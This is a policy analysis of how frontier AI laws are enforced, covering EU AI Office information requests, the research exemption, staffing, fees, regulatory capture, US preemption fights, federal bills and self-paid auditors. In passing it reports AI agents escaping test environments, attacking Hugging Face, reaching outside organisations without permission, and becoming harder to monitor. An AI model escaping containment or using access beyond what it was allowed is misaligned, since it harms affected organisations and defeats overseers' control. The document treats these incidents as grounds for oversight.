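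The Commission has won a case like this before. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, although Facebook staff already knew that this was possible. The Commission sent formal charges in December 2016 and fined the company €110 million in May 2017, without having to prove that the merger had harmed anyone.

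Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for a false answer, a refused request and an unsafe model. Lawfare puts the maximum for refusing a request at 1%, but the Article has no such lower limit. The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum for one late reply, and a court might reduce the fine if it did. Such a fine would be more likely for a deliberate lie about stolen model weights.

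A company can avoid this kind of fine by admitting that its safeguards are poor, but the admission gives the Commission evidence for the harder case about the safeguards themselves. Under EU case law, officials can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The wording of their questions therefore matters a great deal. A company can answer "Describe your approach to containment" with an essay that nobody can prove false, whereas officials can check its answer to "List every occasion since August 2025 on which an agent reached the internet without permission, with the date and the model" against its logs.

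The AI Office could also compare a company's answers with what the company told other authorities. If OpenAI reported far fewer losses of control to the Commission than the more than 80 it allegedly admitted to California's attorney general, for the same period and kind of event, the Commission would have reason to ask why. State attorneys general and the AI Office should agree on a way to share these answers while protecting security details, because a company could currently give each authority a different account and they might not find out.

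### What the Office has asked since August

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request comes first, and a company can be fined for answering it falsely but not for ignoring it. The AI Office seems to follow the same pattern. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, which the company can be fined for ignoring.

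One of the two parts of the August requests required some developers of the most advanced models to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

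The other part concerned copyright and transparency. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier informal questions.

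This was patrol oversight, since the Office did not need a complaint to start it. The questions about theft and outside evaluators are the better sign that the Office intends to look inside companies, but it is less certain whether it can judge the answers.

The AI Office's next requests responded to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, Uuk reports. It also asked about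 evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's more cautious reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of December 6, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had announced no investigation, whereas California's attorney general had sued 118 days after the disclosure.

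These requests fit a regulator that worries about losing in court. The Office started with voluntary documents, then used its mildest compulsory power, and may now open a formal case using the companies' own answers. In an open letter, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to go through the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also note that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Their better suggestion may be that the EU build the capacity to check those claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

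### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

If the Commission opens formal cases over the summer's break-ins, the companies can argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

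Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relies on this text. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definition supports his view, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

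An unnamed Commission official read the Act the other way, saying that the Commission would not police the testing phase itself but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but the exemption contains no exception for accidents. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to collect data. That definition fits a planned trial better than an escape.

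Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would add very little if everything before release were exempt. The companies can reply that it covers only the development history of models they later release, or further work on models already on sale. EU judges often interpret a law in light of its purpose, which here includes preventing loss of control, so the Commission has a reasonable chance of winning this point, though the outcome is too uncertain to rely on.

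Officials could also avoid part of the dispute by focusing on models that were already on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that escaped included the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for testing before release would not clearly protect OpenAI, although the company could argue that a version with its safeguards removed was a different model. The Commission should first establish when each model involved was released.

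The Commission could also treat the escape as evidence about the company. A developer that can't contain an agent in a test may also have weak security or poor risk assessment for its released models, and Article 55 clearly applies to released models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to connect the escape to a particular shortcoming in how the company handles a model it sells in Europe.

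A company that wins this argument could still be fined for giving the Commission a false answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, so the Commission can ask how they manage risk. The break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2, which gives the companies a second defense against a penalty for the escapes. That defense would not cover a misleading reply, because the reply would come after that date.

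Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a model from the EU market, so it is of little use against a dangerous, unreleased prototype on a server in California. Legislators could close this gap by ending the research exemption whenever a model above the compute threshold acts outside its test environment without permission, and by requiring the developer to report the incident within a few days. Ordinary university research would stay exempt because it rarely comes close to that threshold.

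### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen wrote in a parliamentary reply described in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit's staff at 36 in late July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September.

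McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. That number is so close to Stan's 36 that both reporters may have been describing the same team. If all 38 joined the unit, it would almost double in size, and the September figure makes such a sudden increase look unlikely.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The safety unit has about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because some of the other 100 people in the Office also work on general-purpose models, for example on copyright.

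The AI Office is likely to keep preferring letters to its own tests, probably because forty people can handle a lot of correspondence, while testing frontier models takes far more work. Some invented workloads illustrate the difference. If 30 companies each sent 50 documents and each document took two hours to read, the reading would take 3,000 hours, or about two years of work for one official. If a serious evaluation of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks took ten specialists two months, four evaluations in a year would occupy nearly seven people full-time, and they would need the right skills for each. Developers release more than four new models a year.

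The Scientific Panel can help the Office, which has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But the panel's members have other jobs. The panel first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Office is also short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the Office's budget as €46.5 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not enforce a law, started with £100 million. The figures may not cover the same number of years, and the AI Office spends part of its budget on promoting AI. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025, but a bigger budget would not have kept them if they left because of slow hiring and fixed pay scales.

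### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The AI Office has limited staff and must choose which companies to examine, and the Code of Practice influences that choice. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust". Companies that don't sign can expect more information requests and will have to explain their compliance in more detail, according to Lawfare. Signing therefore reduces a company's legal work. It also reduces the Office's work, because officials can check one set of measures across many companies instead of learning each company's method.

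The first requests are consistent with this policy. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some. She did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether non-signatories received more questions. Meta would be the most useful test because it is the best-known large developer that refused to sign. Borak also lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. The October reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories.

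Signing could give a company too much protection before a serious incident, though it clearly gives none afterwards, because a signature does not prove that staff ran the promised tests. The Office could ask signatories for fewer routine documents but choose a few signatories at random each year for a detailed check of their records. The check would take a few days of staff time at a company that had kept its promises.

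### From first question to first fine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to how long a case might take. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, starts with information requests and can accept binding commitments. Its maximum fine is 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's. The table follows the case against X, which led to the first DSA fine.

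| Step | Digital Services Act: X | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the duties | Late August 2023 | August 2, 2026 |
| First formal request | October 12, 2023 | August 24, 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | December 18, 2023 | Reportedly planned for December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 12, 2024 | None yet |
| First fine | December 5, 2025 (€120 million) | None yet |

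The Commission took almost 26 months from its first question to its first fine. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come in October 2028, during the first year of the Illinois audits.

The Commission fined X for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor public archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted data. An official could check each of these from a desk. The Commission had also opened an investigation into how X handled illegal content and manipulation, but the fine did not cover those issues, which required a judgment about whether X's measures were adequate. If the AI Office follows the same course, its first fine will be for a missing summary of training content or a bad answer to a request for information, and a fine for inadequate risk mitigation will take longer.

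Cases that end in commitments have moved much faster. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before launching it. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards program from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. TikTok had little to lose, since the program was new and ran in only two EU countries. A frontier developer would fight harder over its main product, but might give up a risky testing practice almost as easily.

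The AI Office may be slower than the DSA team. Lawfare points out that the earlier team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. The research exemption also gives AI developers a defense that X did not have. But the AI Office sent its first request sooner, and it supervises few companies with systemic-risk models. Two years is a reasonable guess for a contested fine, though it could take much less or much more time.

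### Could developers pay for their own supervision?

The DSA also lets the Commission pay for more staff by charging the largest platforms an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers. Fines don't fund the Office either, because they go into the EU's general budget.

Turnover would be a better basis for the fee than net income, which the DSA's formula uses. Under that formula, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and a frontier developer can have billions in revenue and still lose money because it spends so much on computing. A fee of 0.01% of turnover would cost the $60 billion company in the earlier example $6 million a year, less than it would save by skipping one set of tests. Ten such companies would pay $60 million, more than the Office's whole reported budget of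 about $55 million. Legislators would want a cap for companies such as Google, whose turnover comes mostly from other businesses, and an exemption for small developers.

Critics of fee funding usually object that a regulator becomes dependent on the companies that pay it. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, and in return it accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, after talks between the agency and the industry, so companies can regularly ask for concessions. An AI fee would carry less of this risk if the law fixed the rate permanently and companies owed it regardless of what the Office decided. If the Office's budget instead depends on annual political bargaining, governments worried about competitiveness can quietly underfund it.

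The details of the fee would also have to withstand a legal challenge. Meta and TikTok sued over their DSA fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The companies still had to pay while the Commission corrected this. For AI, legislators could write the method into the law itself. They should also let the Office use the money to hire specialists on flexible contracts, at salaries that can compete with those at Britain's institute, and to rent computing power for its own tests. Washington might call the fee a tax on American companies, but the Commission could respond by publishing what the supervision cost.

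## How companies weaken, delay or support enforcement

Companies that pay a regulator's fees may gain influence over it. They can also affect enforcement by lobbying to remove or postpone a duty, asking for a weaker authority, or paying for campaigns against politicians who favor strict rules. Some frontier developers have also asked governments to regulate them.

### What counts as regulatory capture

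*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971), the best-known account of how industries come to control their regulators, treats regulation as something that industries buy. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes for its products, and the industry can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. Consumers pay for this, but each of them loses too little to organize against it, for the reason Olson gave. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

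*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves an organized interest, usually the industry it supervises, instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when the outcome is bad for the public and industry influence caused it. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law probably fails this test. The department lacked money and expertise, and there is no good evidence that employers caused these shortages.

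Technology companies lobbied against New York's RAISE Act before the state cut its maximum penalties by 90%. Lobbying over a law's text is not capture in itself, since campaign groups do it too. Whether this was capture depends on whether the lower penalties harm the public, which people dispute. I think they do, because they can't deter the most expensive breaches.

Litigation usually carries less risk of regulatory capture than lobbying does. When xAI sued to block California's rule on training data, it had to make its case in public to a judge who also heard from the state. But a company can also sue or resist subpoenas mainly to wear down an authority that has few lawyers.

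Honest reliance on industry expertise is the hardest case to distinguish from regulatory capture. The AI Office's safety staff have to ask a developer how it contains its agents, and they may accept the answer because they have no way to check it. An authority can reduce that risk by making sure that at least one person whom the company doesn't pay can assess each important technical claim.

### What 17 interviews found

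Wei and his colleagues studied how the industry influences AI policy, mainly in the United States. In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. He did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

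| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would mainly hurt innovation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research that officials later rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Describing a model's benefits but leaving out its risks |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Contributing to a legislator's campaign |
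| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling a committee that writes technical standards |

Most of the experts did not think US policy had already been captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out new competitors. In public debate about AI, "capture" often means only the second of these.

The counts are a rough guide. Wei showed the interviewees a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the list may have shaped their answers. Company lobbyists might have described their work differently. Lobbying records support at least the concern about unequal access, since industry organizations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues also report that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private.

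The study is weakest on enforcement, because no authority in the US, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. One foundation employee cited Facebook as a warning. It had let advertisers target housing ads by race for years, partly because the officials responsible for fair-housing law didn't understand how the ad system worked.

To counter these channels of influence, governments can build their own technical staff, pay them better and enforce conflict-of-interest rules when they move to or from industry. They can also fund independent research, give academics access to computing power and data, disclose more about lobbying, and have outsiders review new rules. The researchers suggested no remedy for procedural obstruction, or for officials' tendency to adopt the views of people they know or admire.

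### Postponement in Europe

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

The final law delayed the main high-risk rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies won these delays but none for general-purpose models.

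The Commission had a reasonable case for the delay because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. But a delay also gives opponents more time to seek another one, and it disadvantages companies that spent money to comply on time. The general-purpose rules may have avoided a delay partly because the Code of Practice already gave companies a way to comply without finished standards. Legislators elsewhere could copy this by writing into the law an interim standard that applies automatically if the official one is late.

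### Preemption in the United States

*Preemption* occurs when the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. If Congress preempted SB 53, AI developers would no longer have to meet its requirements, and California's attorney general could no longer penalize violations.

In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) afterward described state AI laws as "safe for now".

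In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, ask the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threaten to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid. It could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, but that became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork, most of which comes from other states.

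The order did not change the duties, dates or enforcers in the three frontier laws, and New York and Illinois enacted theirs after it. The threat of a federal lawsuit may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, but that effect is hard to observe.

Supporters of preemption also went back to Congress. Companies had asked for a single federal transparency rule to replace several state ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*, and a White House framework proposed to override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the preemption clause covered state laws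 that specifically regulate AI model development. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In September, Senate negotiators offered stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By December, none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

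Preemption could improve enforcement, since a federal agency with 200 engineers would probably police developers better than three attorneys general. But Congress might abolish the state duties first and never fund the agency. If legislators preempt state laws, they should keep those laws in force until the federal regulator has hired its staff and issued its first rules, and restore them if Congress later cuts the regulator's budget below a set level.

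### Campaign money and trade threats

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who writes and enforces the law. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It favors a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act as a New York legislator. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to its own political groups, mostly for state races.

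Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless it comes with strong federal rules. These are early sums, not totals for the November elections. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 elections to be far larger.

By December 2026, the money had not led to preemption or changed any duty, date or enforcer in the frontier laws. It may have made some legislators more cautious, though that would leave little evidence. It would probably have the most influence in races for attorney general, where a few million dollars could matter a great deal. This is another reason to let a second official sue when the attorney general declines.

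In Europe, companies can benefit from US government pressure. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in the EU's digital rules. The next month, the US trade representative named Mistral AI among the European companies that could face restrictions in response to the EU's treatment of American companies.

Those trade threats did not move the August 2026 date or take any power from the AI Office, though they may have slowed its formal cases. A government can dislike a foreign law without a company's encouragement, so not every trade threat is regulatory capture. But Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in early 2025 that companies should raise discriminatory treatment by the EU with their home government. The Commission could protect the AI Office by publishing the reasons for opening or closing each case, which would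 make a sudden change of course after a trade meeting easier to notice.

### Why some companies ask for enforcement

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why businesses support regulation. Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops were closed. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

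In AI policy, campaign groups are the nearest equivalent of the Baptists. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate in September. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and for strong state laws to stay in place. A developer that supported these rules because they hurt someone else would be a bootlegger.

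A developer has at least three selfish reasons to want enforcement. One is to bind its rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that their competitors have to match them. If a developer already spends $10 million on tests before each release, a rule that requires such tests costs it nothing extra but makes competitors pay for them too. The rule only has this effect if an authority enforces it, because otherwise competitors can promise the tests and skip them.

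This is different from the older complaint that large companies use regulation to shut out small ones. The state laws place most duties on large developers, so if anything they favor startups. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei's 17 interviews. One interviewee, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

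Enforcement can also reassure customers. A hospital can't inspect a developer's test records, but it may trust a published safety claim more if a false one could lead to a fine. This gives honest developers an advantage over dishonest ones.

The third reason is to avoid a harsher law. On December 3, six companies agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". Missing the deadline breaks no law, but a company that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor could breach SB 53's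 ban on misleading statements. The accord lets the companies show progress while Congress considers making audits compulsory.

#### Testing companies' stated positions

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But general support for regulation commits a company to little, and its position on the details of a bill shows more about what it wants.

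Anthropic offers the best test because it presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes three features that would weaken enforcement:

- Outside evaluators would assess each developer, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
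- To block a dangerous model, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The bill would preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

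Hashim thought the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on an earlier bill. He also linked its restrictions on the government to Anthropic's experience as a target of the Trump administration. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved before an official can stop its product. But that experience does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why a court should weigh only one side's harms. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would be revised.

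Yandle's theory fits this episode only partly. His Baptists and bootleggers wanted the same law, but safety campaigners attacked Anthropic's draft as soon as they saw it. Anthropic and the campaigners both wanted federal regulation but disagreed about who should be able to enforce it and how easily. A wish to avoid a harsher law explains the draft better than a wish to damage rivals, because its limits on government power would have protected every developer.

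Legislators can test whether a company's support for regulation is sincere by asking about the provisions that an authority could use against it. They could ask whether the company would support evaluator standards that it didn't write, and whether it would accept an emergency order that takes effect before a full trial, provided that a judge reviews the order within days. Agreeing to both would be much better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation.

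### Could other professions capture an AI regulator?

AI companies are not the only organized interest that might influence an AI regulator. Dean Ball argued in 2024 that professions threatened by AI could do it too. He set out the argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, using California's later-vetoed SB 1047 as the example. The bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' safety certifications. His argument has five steps:

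1. Over 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers.
2. Regulators respond to pressure from such groups, and from the politicians those groups influence.
3. An agency created to prevent catastrophes may have little to do if catastrophes are rare, so its staff will look for other ways to prove their value.
4. The same general-purpose models will power both the dangerous uses and the useful ones, so the agency will have power over products that compete with the professions.
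5. Vague legal tests, such as "reasonable" assurance of safety, will give it grounds to act, and grateful politicians may reward it with more staff and authority.

Ball imagines parents using AI to teach their children at home while public schools lose students. The teachers' union asks whether the models are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The regulator has no power over curricula, but it can re-examine the developer's safety paperwork and find it inadequate. Ball concludes that such a regulator would almost certainly block or hinder many beneficial uses of AI.

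His first two premises are hard to dispute. Stigler's 1971 article also covered occupational licensing, which many professions have used to limit competition. His third premise looks weaker after the escapes of 2026, and the AI Office is already short of staff. A frontier regulator is unlikely to run out of work soon, though it might in 15 years.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on how legislators write the law. SB 1047 would have let the agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models. Ball feared the agency would use that power to reach whole industries. SB 53 gives no agency that power, and lost teaching jobs fall far outside its definition of catastrophic risk. An attorney general who stretched that definition to please a union would probably lose in court.

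A regulator that must approve every model before release would be easier to misuse. It could cost a developer millions of dollars by delaying approval by a month, without needing a judge to agree. Ball's argument is therefore stronger against licensing than against the state laws.

One reader replied to Ball that having no agency could lead to something worse, because after a scandal politicians would not accept that nobody was in charge and might pass a broader law in a panic. Leaving out a specialist regulator also would not stop interest groups from lobbying. Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under general consumer-protection laws, so a union that wants to obstruct AI teaching can already lobby an attorney general with very broad powers. The decision would be left to officials who know less about the technology than a specialist regulator would.

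AI companies would also oppose the professions. A congressional staffer told Wei that industry lobbied on AI much more than anyone else did. This makes teachers less likely to capture the regulator, but a regulator lobbied by both sides won't necessarily serve the public. A better protection is to list the safety grounds on which the regulator can block a model, exclude harm to competitors or existing professions from those grounds, require published reasons, and give the developer a quick appeal.

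### Three federal bills

The three main frontier AI proposals in Congress in December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act revises the bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the same 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model as the state laws. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. The table follows Hashim and colleagues.

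| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Safety standards set by the government |
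| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

FRONTIER would change enforcement least. It would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, a power that no state framework law provides, but it has no binding standards, so the regulator would have less to enforce before a danger became obvious. Much would depend on the private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, supported the July version because he wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could also reward the most lenient verifiers, which is a problem for any system of paid auditors.

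MONITOR would change the burden of proof the most. Today, an attorney general has to prove a breach after it happens. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before release, so a company that hid its test results might not get approval. Licensing would do less about models that are dangerous before release, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, unless approval also depended on how the developer ran its tests.

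SAFE AI comes closest to patrol oversight. Evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release. The regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company hacked by a model would have a clear reason to sue. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority".

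Commenting on another federal blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, has the capacity to test them. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thought government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Placing four evaluators at each of five companies would take only 20 people, though they would need specialists to support them.

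Evaluators who work inside a company every day may start to see things its way. Wei and his colleagues had no remedy for this kind of influence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has faced this accusation over the examiners it places inside large banks. In 2014, Carmen Segarra, who had examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. Congress could require evaluators to move to a different developer every year or two, send their findings to a team that has never worked inside the company, and wait before taking a job with any developer they tested.

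Timing is a more immediate weakness. SAFE AI would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it passed in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audit duties. None of the bills has passed, and SAFE AI is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Even with Democrats in control of both houses from January, a bill would normally need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

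All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, so state attorneys general would remain as a second set of enforcers. Dealing with more than one authority would burden developers, and the regulators should agree on a common format for reports to reduce that burden. But a company that won over the Commerce Department could still face enforcement by California, so capturing the federal regulator would be less useful.

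## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

Illinois relies on private auditors to check whether large AI developers keep their promises, but each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract gains from a clean report. If an audit firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years, a critical report could cost it $5 million. Missing a serious breach could damage the firm's reputation, but only if somebody finds out, and a skipped safety test often has no visible consequences.

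The best-known example is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both companies collapsed within two years.

This can happen even when auditors are honest. An auditor who has spent months with a client's staff may sincerely accept their reasons for missing a deadline. Money also seems to affect judgment in less dramatic cases. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies probably had more business at stake.

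### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly set out the audit procedure in the Act:

1. Each year from January 1, 2028, a large developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A company that qualifies as large later has 90 days to start.
2. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay a fee, but the fee can't depend on the audit's results.
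3. The developer gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
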